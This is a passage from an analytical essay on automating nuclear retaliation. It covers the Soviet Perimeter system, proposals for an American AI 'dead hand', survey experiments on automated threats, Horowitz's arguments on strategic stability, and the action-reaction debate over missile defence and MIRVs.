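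In interviews with BDM, an American defence contractor, in the early 1990s, several former Soviet officials disagreed about whether their country had built a fully automatic system for launching its missiles. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Russia had a system which would launch every missile automatically, even if the whole leadership was dead. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that the military had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official responsible for arms policy, called the system "definitely operational" by the early 1980s, but said that someone had to switch it on by hand. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev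 turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, who himself told BDM that an automatic system existed.

Some of these accounts could be consistent if Moscow rejected a fully automatic design and deployed a semi-automatic one. Hoffman gives roughly this explanation, saying Soviet planners drew up a machine that would launch with no human action and decided the idea was crazy. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, also says a person has to act before the missiles launch. In 1993 Bruce Blair, an American expert, described a system that would send the launch signals by itself once someone had turned it on, but by 2007 he was calling it semi-automatic. The later accounts mostly favour the semi-automatic version, although all of them depend on people's memories of a secret programme.

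If they are right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but did not fully automate retaliation, because the officers in the bunker still had to decide whether to fire. That made the commitment to retaliate less certain, since the officers would face the problem the machine was supposed to solve, which was that firing would save nobody once their country was gone. An attacker could hope that they would refuse. But they might also notice that something other than an attack had shaken the sensors and cut the line.

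Yarynich argued that Perimeter made Soviet leaders less hasty. Without it, a leader warned of an attack could launch and risk starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, or wait and risk dying before he could reply. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the missiles would probably still fly if Moscow was destroyed. Thompson quotes another Russian specialist, Alexander Zheleznyakov, who said that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

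The best argument for Perimeter is that automatic retaliation could mean fewer launches on warning. That depends on the design, because Perimeter could calm a leader only by waiting for explosions on the ground. A system that fired on a radar track would have automated the hasty decision. The argument also comes from people who worked on such weapons, so it is good evidence of what they intended but weaker evidence of what a frightened leader would have done.

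### Why keep a deterrent secret?

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent an attack because Moscow has not yet told anyone about it. The real Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter either. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* notes that experts have published articles about the system only since the early 1990s, when the Cold War was ending or over. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

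The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) gives Thompson's explanation for why the Soviets kept the system secret. They were secretive by habit, and they worried that the Americans would disable the system if they knew about it. But Thompson was more interested in a third reason, that the Soviets had built the system "to deter themselves". For that purpose, only the Soviet leaders had to know that they could safely wait before retaliating.

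However, a secret machine can do little to change an enemy's mind. In the earlier arithmetic, the attacker acts on its own estimate of the chance of a reply, and a machine it has never heard of doesn't change that estimate. But in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin say that the United States did become aware of Perimeter and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, the system did deter a decapitation strike, though they don't say when this happened. Woolsey's surprise doesn't disprove their account, since ABC News also found that senior officials in both countries were still reluctant to discuss the subject in 2009.

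### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to consider a system of its own, mainly because warning times keep shrinking. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach America. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A RAND engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Lowther and McGiffin also worry about stealthy cruise missiles that could destroy American command links before anyone noticed an attack.

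They describe three other options before proposing their own. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways, and decide how to respond afterwards. This would mean accepting many American deaths, perhaps including the president's, and changing a modernisation plan already due to cost $494 billion over ten years. The country could instead strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they call contrary to American values. Or it could station missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they too had less time to react, and hope that the shared danger would lead them to negotiate. They think this is how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about.

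Their fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, chooses among responses the president has already approved, and directs the forces. It would go further than Perimeter because it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming missiles. They admit that AI fails often and that nobody can train a machine on repeated nuclear wars the way engineers trained one to play Go. They also say their main concern is that the government does something about decision time, not which option it chooses.

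*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, gives more detail. After taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during a real attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match them to the nearest scenario and authorise the response by itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary, which would solve the problem of secrecy. To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the data went any further, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

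That last safeguard is weaker than it looks, partly because the algorithms could make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes something harmless for an attack once in 100 tries. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a million tries. If a tenth of each one's errors came from something that fooled all three, such as an unusual pattern of sunlight on clouds, all three would be wrong together about once in a thousand. And when the algorithms disagreed, the decision would go back to people, who by Lowther and McGiffin's own account have almost no time to make it.

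They say an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, which let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike. But their automatic mode responds to weapons that are still incoming, so it is closer to launch on warning without a person making the decision, and it would give up the delay that made Perimeter reassuring.

*Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin answer that the president still makes the decision, only earlier. But the president would be deciding without having seen the crisis. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, writing in *War on the Rocks* in 2024, argue that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that helps people recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

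Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will be hugely useful for early warning and detection but that "pressing the button must stay with the president". His position would allow something like the proposal's manual mode but not its automatic one.

The United States could also deal with the threat to its command links by delegating launch authority to people. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave subordinates this authority in various circumstances. An officer on a submarine might refuse to fire, or might fire without good reason, but an attacker who would be deterred by even a small chance of retaliation can't count on every officer refusing. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a force built to survive an attack could deter one. They don't show that the current chance of US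 retaliation is so low that automating it would change an enemy's decision.

### Testing automated threats on voters and MPs

No government has openly used an automated launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments, recording their predictions before they collected the data. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Putin warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

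Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both scenarios, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it. The earlier version of the paper also reports a comparison with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons.

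The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and dropped the sentences saying that a computer, or Putin, would ultimately decide. The third, in October 2024, had 117 British MPs and used the second study's wording. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if automation had no effect.

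| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would go nuclear | 12.3 points higher (*p* < 0.001) | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower (*p* < 0.05) | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower (*p* ≈ 0.02) |
| Expected chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

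In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 per cent when Putin controlled it. With about 400 people in each group, sampling error alone could plausibly put the true gap anywhere from 4 to 14 points. The nine-point effect among MPs, equivalent to ten or eleven MPs, is even less precise, since a *p*-value of 0.02 implies a range of roughly 1 to 17 points. Automation also left many members of the public undeterred, with between 42 and 47 per cent in the first study still wanting to cross the line.

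Schwartz and Horowitz call their own evidence "somewhat inconsistent", and it only partly supports the theory that commitment makes a threat more believable and so makes the target back down. The public in both studies found the automated threat more believable, but only in the first were they significantly less willing to defy it. MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but found it no more believable, putting the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but neither depends on the threat becoming more believable, as the theory does.

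Making the threat explicitly nuclear increased the MPs' willingness to back down more than automating it did. In the earlier version of the paper, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control scored 0.39 points higher than a vague warning on a seven-point scale of willingness to back down. The automated threat scored 0.56 points higher than the vague warning, so automation added 0.17 points.

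Explicit nuclear threats also produced a backlash. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to raise military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to increase the backlash, but found no significant difference between the automated threat and the one under Putin's control. They suspect that opinions could not harden much further. A government that was going to make an explicit nuclear threat anyway might therefore provoke little extra backlash from the foreign public by automating it.

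The experiments test whether an invader can use automation to keep others from helping its victim. They do not test the best case for automatic retaliation, which concerns a state that wants to survive a strike on its leadership. The people surveyed about Estonia also did not risk the destruction of London if they chose wrongly.

### Coercion, bluffs and two machines

A state could use the same hardware for defence or coercion, changing only the condition that triggers it. Perimeter's trigger was nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the trigger in the Estonia scenario is NATO's use of missiles or strike aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the Soviet system fundamentally defensive but warn that a state could use a similar one to protect a conquest. A rival would struggle to tell which condition was in force, so even a government that wanted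 only to guarantee its second strike would give its neighbours reason to fear blackmail.

A state could also lie about having such a system. The attacker in the earlier example gives up once the chance of a reply exceeds 5 per cent, and thinks that human officers would reply 2 per cent of the time. If it also thinks there is a one-in-20 chance that the victim has a machine which is certain to fire, the total chance of a reply is about 7 per cent, and it does not attack. The victim's claim would therefore deter the attacker even if the attacker thought it almost certainly false. This is a reason to pretend to have a dead hand rather than build one, since a system that doesn't exist can't fire by accident.

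But bluffing is easy, so rivals learn to discount such claims. If the attacker thought there was only a one in 50 chance that the machine was real, its estimate of the chance of a reply would drop to about 4 per cent and the bluff would fail. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly or telling the target in private. Their experiments don't test whether a rival would believe the claim, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real rival would also have to guess whether the owner had kept a secret override, which would make the system safer but make the commitment a bluff.

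Talking about the system can also provoke the other side. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand in a public post. On 1 August Donald Trump replied that he had ordered two American nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev was not announcing that anyone had switched the system on, so the exchange is only weak evidence about whether a serious threat would work.

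The argument so far assumes that only one side has automated its retaliation. In the game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works because the other driver can still turn. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Two states that each automated a threat over the same territory would be in that position, and each would have an incentive to commit before the other had time to think.

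Two purely retaliatory systems need not collide in this way, because neither fires until it registers an attack. Each could still protect its owner from decapitation. But the victim of a mistaken strike would no longer have the chance to recognise the mistake and hold its fire, as the earlier false-alarm calculation allowed. Suppose each machine launches by mistake once in 1,000 years, and a human government would answer a mistaken strike 30 per cent of the time. If one machine faces a human government, the machine's mistakes start a nuclear exchange about 0.3 times in 1,000 years. If two machines that always answer face each other, mistakes start one about twice in that period, nearly seven times as often. If both machines waited for explosions on the ground, as Perimeter reportedly did, a false radar track could not set either off, though a real missile launched by mistake still might.

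## The case that states will stop short of full automation

Governments can see that two automatic retaliation systems could start a war by mistake, which gives them a reason not to build one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that this reason will be enough for many nuclear powers. Michael Horowitz, who ran the experiments on automated threats with Schwartz, worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. As he and his colleagues did in 2019, he expects the choice to depend mainly on how much a state trusts its second-strike capability, with more confident states less likely to use AI in ways that could let a war escalate at machine speed.

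### Secure and insecure arsenals

Suppose that letting a machine launch missiles adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accidental launch, and that an accidental launch would be as bad as suffering a disarming attack. A government with submarines hidden at sea puts its chance of suffering such an attack at one in 10,000 a year. Even if the machine eliminated this danger, it would add ten times as much risk as it removed. A government with a few missiles at known sites puts the chance at one in 100 a year and thinks the machine would halve it. By that estimate, the machine would remove five times as much risk as it added. The two governments could therefore sensibly reach opposite decisions even if they were equally afraid of accidents.

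A secure second strike also changes the delegation game. In that game, a government facing an automated rival chose to automate because that gave it a payoff of 1, while supervising gave it 0. If its submarines can retaliate however slowly it decides, being slower than its rival does it much less harm. Suppose its payoff for supervising against an automated rival rises from 0 to 1.5, while automating when the rival supervises gives it 2 because of the accidents automation causes. It now does better by supervising whatever the rival does, so it no longer has to guess whether the rival has automated.

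Confidence of this kind may be one reason why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in the core of their nuclear forces. Horowitz expects North Korea, or even Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. Russia fits this pattern less well. It has a very large arsenal, yet in 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Experts disagree about whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. Horowitz suggests that Russia may expect to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. That is plausible, but adding a second cause to explain Russia makes the rule harder to test.

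Horowitz raises the possibility in a footnote that a weak state would have less need of dangerous automation if a larger arsenal or better launchers made it feel safer. If so, a treaty that capped warheads but left a small power's missiles exposed might slow the growth of arsenals while intensifying the race in reaction time.

Horowitz says openly that AI has entered nuclear systems too recently for anyone to settle the question with evidence.

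### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Even a cautious state can misjudge how well a machine performs. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which people's belief in a technology and its real performance change at different speeds.

Suppose a missile-warning algorithm reads 90 per cent of signals correctly, but its operators believe the figure is 99. They will check it too little in this first stage, which Horowitz calls the automation bias period. Engineers then improve the algorithm to 99 per cent, but after some embarrassing failures the operators believe it gets only 80 per cent right. In this second stage, the trust gap, people reject help they should accept. In the third, calibration, experience brings operators' beliefs into line with the algorithm's actual performance.

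Trust gaps can be harmful. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles had already matured, and their army probably fought worse as a result. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw mistakes being made lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person. In nuclear warning, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore an algorithm that had correctly spotted a false alarm. A slight gap might be useful, though, because officers who doubt a good algorithm will keep checking it.

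The danger is greatest when enthusiastic militaries put an algorithm into service before researchers have fixed its faults. Horowitz reasons that very fast progress would reduce this danger because researchers would fix the faults sooner, and that very slow progress would reduce it because militaries would be more willing to wait. Together with his argument about second strikes, this suggests that strong states can keep new systems in testing until this early period has passed. A state that fears losing its missiles next year can't wait as long, so it is more likely to field a system that its officers still overrate.

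Calibration may never be complete in nuclear warning. Developers have to train these algorithms on simulated attacks, a problem Horowitz also discussed in an interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). Officers can learn from ordinary days how often a system raises a false alarm, but without real attacks to compare it with, they can't learn how often it would miss one. The life cycle is also only a rough sketch. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never had a period of hype, and a government can't use the model to tell which stage it is in.

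### Who wants to give up control?

Horowitz thinks militaries would not put up with machines that do not work properly, though many warnings about automation assume they would. Militaries test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American forces. Militaries can drop this caution to meet a deadline, as the Osprey's skipped tests show, but nuclear weapons give officers much stronger reasons to insist on it. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general then in charge of the American air force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said, "I like the man in the loop". In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It also chose not to pursue an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber.

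Political leaders usually avoid committing themselves in advance to a response, because they want to decide for themselves how far a conflict goes. In Schelling's account of the game of chicken, a driver wins by throwing away the steering wheel, but most leaders would rather keep control. If the later accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, are right, the Soviet leadership also preferred to leave the last decision to officers in a bunker rather than automate it.

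Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch and must never launch by accident. Horowitz and colleagues call this the "always-never dilemma" and cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks that meeting both demands is effectively impossible. Automatic launch improves readiness but makes accidents harder to prevent. A state with a secure second-strike force is already ready enough, so its strategic interests support its generals' caution about automation. A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack has a strategic reason to automate despite that caution.

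The wish for control can also lead a ruler towards automation if he distrusts his own officers. An autocrat who fears a coup may worry that they could refuse an order or turn their weapons on him, and automation would leave fewer people between him and a launch. Horowitz therefore expects such regimes to accept more risk in their nuclear forces, although an autocrat's dislike of delegating might hold him back at first.

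Some recent evidence points to restraint in the United States. Depp and Scharre told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Horowitz would predict this for a secure nuclear power, but priorities can change much faster than arsenals. The restraint also may not extend beyond nuclear weapons, because the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that future wars may require fully autonomous systems.

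### When a faster decision gains nothing

Deciding faster helps a defender only if the incoming weapons would otherwise arrive before it could respond. Suppose enemy missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, and a country needs six minutes to detect them and four to launch its own. Its president has 20 minutes to decide. If she takes 12, her missiles leave eight minutes before the first warheads land. A computer that decided instantly would launch them 12 minutes earlier, but they escape destruction either way. Her taking 12 minutes also gives another sensor that long to show that the alarm was false.

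If submarine-launched missiles cut the warning time to 15 minutes, a leader has five minutes left to decide. An algorithm that reduced detection from six minutes to two would give her nine. Horowitz thinks automation could make a hasty launch less likely in this way. People under time pressure tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1. A few more minutes leave room for slower reasoning, which he calls System 2. If her own missiles are on submarines that the enemy can't find, she may not need to decide before the warheads land.

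Machine-speed decisions matter most where weapons act almost at once, as in short-range missile fights, attacks on computer networks and combat with lasers. A flash war is therefore more likely between two ships than between nuclear powers on different continents. But a fast fight can set off a slower one. If an automated cyber-attack accidentally spread into a nuclear command system, the state under attack could mistake it for the start of a first strike and use its remaining minutes to prepare a launch.

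### Defences that need not provoke

States would have less reason to automate in response to each other if they could protect themselves without alarming anyone. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The second is whether a rival can tell a defensive military posture from an offensive one. Together these give four possible worlds. The automated systems in the table are modern illustrations, not his own examples.

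| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell defence from offence** | Doubly dangerous: a national missile shield backed by accurate missiles | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be safe: a mobile air-defence battery |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible: a warning radar facing very fast missiles | Doubly stable: a close-in gun fixed beside a runway |

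A gun beside a runway that fires automatically at missiles in the last few seconds of their flight poses very little threat to other countries. It can't reach the country that launched the missiles or follow an army across a border. If it is also cheaper than the missiles it stops, both sides can buy as many as they like without making each other less safe.

A missile shield over a whole country can make a first strike more attractive, even though it only blocks attacks. Suppose country A's shield can stop 100 warheads and country B has 500. If B strikes first, 400 get through, so the shield has hardly helped. If A strikes first and destroys 460 of B's warheads on the ground, the shield can stop all 40 that remain. A may have built the shield purely out of fear, but B has to plan for the second case, and one obvious response is to launch on warning. Jervis pointed out that nuclear deterrence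 is counterintuitive in this way. Protecting cities can be threatening because it frees the shield's owner to attack, while protecting missiles can reassure both sides because it preserves the ability to retaliate.

The other two worlds are less extreme. In one, a rival can't be sure whether a weapon is meant for defence or attack, but defence is cheaper. An air-defence battery on trucks, for example, can guard a city or cover an invasion, as Egypt's air defences did when it attacked Israel in 1973. The competition still tends to settle down. If each side needs only 50 cents of new weapons to offset a dollar of the other's spending, an extra $100 million prompts a reply of $50 million, then $25 million, and so on, much as in Richardson's stable case. In the other world, the warning radar threatens nobody and may give its owner time to think, but an aggressor can still win if the missiles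 are fast enough.

Where a state puts its gun also matters. On a warship, the same gun sails with an attacking fleet, which was Navy B's original complaint about Navy A. Even fixed defences can help an aggressor by protecting one border while it attacks across another. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of central Europe to rethink their policies once they saw that fortifications in the west kept France from entering Germany.

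Automation makes Jervis's second question harder to answer. A rival can see that a gun stands on concrete and can estimate its range, but it can't see whether the software controlling the gun would also order a strike on the launcher. Governments can get the first question wrong too. Before the First World War, Europe's leaders thought attack had a large advantage, and trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, with enormous loss of life. Leaders in the overconfident stage of Horowitz's life cycle could likewise overestimate the advantage of automated attack and arm against a greater threat than they face.

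Harmless defences also can't settle a real conflict of interests. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, Gavin recalls his surprise at realising that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. Two governments that want incompatible things may keep automating even if they understand each other perfectly well.

### Where the limits could give way

Horowitz's main argument depends on states' confidence that they have a secure second strike, which AI could weaken. A secure second strike depends largely on hiding, and AI is good at searching large amounts of data for hidden things. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, warn that new technologies and their spread to new actors put future stability between nuclear rivals in doubt.

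A truck-mounted missile launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres in the 20 minutes an attacker might need to pass on its position and hit it. It could then be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If machines cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to a sixteenth of that, about 79 square kilometres, and roads and terrain would narrow it further. But the attacker would have to find and hit every launcher at once, across a large country that was trying to hide them, and Horowitz thinks the chance of failure would make most attackers hesitate.

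Submarines are harder still to find. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and communicate poorly through water, and watching even a known chokepoint would take a very large number of sensors. Having several submarines at sea also helps. If an enemy has an 80 per cent chance of tracking each submarine, and the chances are independent, it has only a 41 per cent chance of tracking all of a group of four. Better surveillance would therefore alarm the smallest nuclear powers, which may have only one submarine at sea, before it gave anyone a reliable way to disarm the largest. But one technical breakthrough could expose all four submarines together, and a government may lose confidence merely because it suspects a breakthrough.

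The limits are therefore weakest where an accident may be most likely, in a poor or isolated state with few missiles and little money for testing. Horowitz also expects such states to be less willing to sign agreements on human control. A stronger country that feared a weaker neighbour's automatic launch system might look harder for ways to destroy the system first, which would give the neighbour more reason to keep it switched on.

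A limit on automation that holds in peacetime may not hold in a crisis. Fast conventional fighting could make a government believe it was about to lose before it had time to think, and tempt it to launch on warning or give its officers launch authority in advance. Horowitz replies that nuclear planners have always allowed for conventional defeat, so a quick defeat need not undermine deterrence. He concedes that the reply is weaker when the same command links carry conventional and nuclear orders, since an attack meant to disrupt one could also cut off the other. And if a state has a system that, like Perimeter, stays off until a crisis, decades of human control would not show what its government would do when frightened.

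### What would count against this view

The clearest evidence against Horowitz would be a state with a secure arsenal that let machines launch its nuclear weapons anyway. For a fair test, researchers would have to judge the state's confidence in advance, from its submarines at sea, its mobile launchers and its doctrine. Otherwise they could explain away such a case by deciding afterwards that the state must have felt insecure. If North Korea kept people in charge for decades despite its weakness, that would count against the link he draws between insecurity and automation, but support the broader view that states will stop short of full automation.

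Military exercises could show whether faster detection gives people more time to decide. If a new warning system saves four minutes but commanders then set the decision deadline four minutes earlier, people have no more time than before. It would count against Jervis's argument if a fixed, short-range defence led a rival to automate its attacks. A military's peacetime restraint would have meant little if it kept people in the loop through years of exercises but removed them in its first serious crisis.

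## Does one side's automation cause the other's? Missile defence and drones

According to the *action-reaction* claim, each side's arms decisions are mainly responses to the other's. Missile defence is the classic case, and the US government has declassified much of its internal debate on it. The drone war in Ukraine is less documented but more closely tied to automation, because both armies have handed parts of an attack to software. In each case it matters whether a side responded with more weapons or more automation, since only the second is counter-automation.

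### McNamara's argument

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described six sites under construction with 16 launchers each, for a total of 96 by 1970–71. American intelligence thought the system could handle a small attack on the Moscow area but not a very heavy one. The United States could easily have mounted a heavy attack, since its alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, according to McNamara's (1967) *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*. If each of the 96 interceptors had destroyed a warhead, more than 2,100 would have been left.

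The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, wanted Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, to build a missile defence system called Nike-X around 25 American cities. McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson that defending cities against a full Soviet attack would force Moscow to enlarge its missile force, leaving Americans no safer. His own department had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on decoys and other devices for getting past Soviet defences, and it was planning new missiles with several warheads each. He expected the Soviet Union to respond to American defences in the same way.

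McNamara made the argument public in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon reprints the central passage in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). McNamara said that whatever either side intends, its actions "or even realistically potential actions" necessarily trigger reactions on the other side, and that this "fuels an arms race". The word "necessarily" makes the claim very strong. Including potential actions makes it hard to disprove, because almost any weapon can count as a response to something a rival might have built.

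McNamara then announced that the United States would build a missile defence anyway, a light system aimed at China and later named Sentinel. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records him distinguishing it from a heavy nationwide system, which he thought would strongly motivate the Soviets to offset it. He had written in an earlier memorandum that a light system might hold American deaths from a Chinese attack below two million if China had 75 missiles. Others saw the system as something to trade. "We were missing a card. This is it," a RAND expert said in Time's *The Missing Card*.

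Sentinel is hard to call simply a reaction to Moscow's defences. McNamara's memorandum listed six developments that had made the decision urgent. Two were Soviet (more missiles and the Moscow system) and one was Chinese. The other three were American: Nike-X was nearly ready to build, the Joint Chiefs wanted it, and Congress had voted money for it. State Department historians describe the Joint Chiefs as its main promoters, who made good use of uncertainty about a second Soviet system called Tallinn. Intelligence analysts at first disagreed about whether Tallinn was meant to stop bombers or missiles, but eventually concluded that it was weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation.

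In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos. Safeguard became operational in October 1975 but ran for a few months because Congress voted to shut it down.

### Why missiles got several warheads

The best-known answer to missile defence is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and sends each towards its own target. Suppose a defender has 100 interceptors and each one destroys one warhead. An attacker with 100 single-warhead missiles gets nothing through. If the same 100 missiles carry three warheads each, 200 warheads get through.

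The United States put multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, and the Soviet Union did the same in 1975 and 1978. These dates seem to fit a simple sequence in which the Soviet Union builds a defence, the United States adds warheads to overcome it, and the Soviet Union copies the United States. Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, told the story roughly this way in 1975. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), an article by his grandson, recounts how he compared the two countries to "apes on a treadmill" and urged the United States to step off first.

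The first link in that sequence, from Moscow's missile defence to American MIRVs, is weaker than it looks. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American decision, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, telling Congress in 1968 that the idea began as a way to hit more targets. In 1961–62 planners had found they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, so they considered splitting each missile's payload. Melvin Laird, who became defence secretary in 1969, told a Senate committee that Congress had started funding MIRVs before anyone knew of the Moscow system.

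Laird would normally have had good reason to blame the Soviets, which makes his denial more convincing. But he spoke when talks on limiting missile defence were expected, which gave him a motive to justify MIRVs on other grounds. If MIRVs existed only to get past defences, an agreement to ban the defences would have removed the reason for having them.

The technology also became available at a convenient time. According to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, which summarises a declassified history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, 1962 was the key year. By then, designers had made thermonuclear weapons small enough for MIRVs, and engineers had built space vehicles that could drop several satellites into different orbits. In *The Origins of MIRV*, the physicist and former Pentagon official Herbert York argued that several independent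 lines of research led to MIRVs, and that cutting any of them would have made little difference to the result.

*The Origin of MIRV* disputes this, concluding that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons." Part of its evidence is that the Soviet Union showed a similar ability early in the 1960s but did not go on to develop MIRVs at that time. Its first Venus probes released a second vehicle from a satellite already in orbit.

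Some of McNamara's reasons for supporting MIRVs concerned his generals more than the Soviet Union. The military was asking for many more missiles, and MIRVs let him cover more targets without buying them. They also gave him an argument that missile defence was futile. The Joint Chiefs had at first preferred one large warhead per missile, and civilian officials reportedly had to persuade them.

Soviet defences still influenced American missile design. In November 1963 the US Navy got permission to define a new submarine missile that would be better at reaching defended cities. This became Poseidon, and a year later the Navy was told to give it MIRVs and to work towards hitting hardened military targets. The United States would probably have built MIRVs without a Soviet defence, though perhaps later or in smaller numbers. When the two countries agreed to limit their defences in 1972, the Americans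 kept their MIRVs and, the physicist Richard Garwin recalled, "did not really consider giving them up".

### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought there was no arms race to explain. He disputed a popular version of the action-reaction claim, in which American officials always exaggerate Soviet plans, build too much as a precaution, and so push the Soviets into building more. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) checked this version against 51 long-range forecasts that American defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971. Each forecast gave a high and a low figure for the number of Soviet missiles or bombers at a later date.

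| Forecast figure | Times it exceeded the real Soviet force |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 51 |
| Middle of the range | 2 of 51 |
| High | 9 of 51 |

On average, the middle forecast for Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles was two-thirds of the actual number. Many of those missiles were already in place or under construction when the officials made their forecasts. The Soviets added about three times as many beyond these as the officials had forecast.

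American spending on strategic forces was falling too. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, calculated that it fell from more than $19 billion in the peak years of 1956–61 to $6.77 billion in 1974, adjusted for inflation. The total explosive power of the stockpile in 1972 was 40 per cent of its peak. He thought a country should not be described as racing unless it was at least accelerating its arms build-up.

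Wohlstetter also objected to the logic of the action-reaction claim. A government may decide not to act because it expects a strong reaction, or go ahead because it expects none. McNamara, for example, refused to build a heavy defence of cities because he expected a strong reaction. In the early 1950s, American planners underestimated how soon they would face Soviet missiles and began building huge air defences. If "reaction" can mean spending more, spending less or doing nothing, Wohlstetter wrote, then the claim is only a "portentous tautology".

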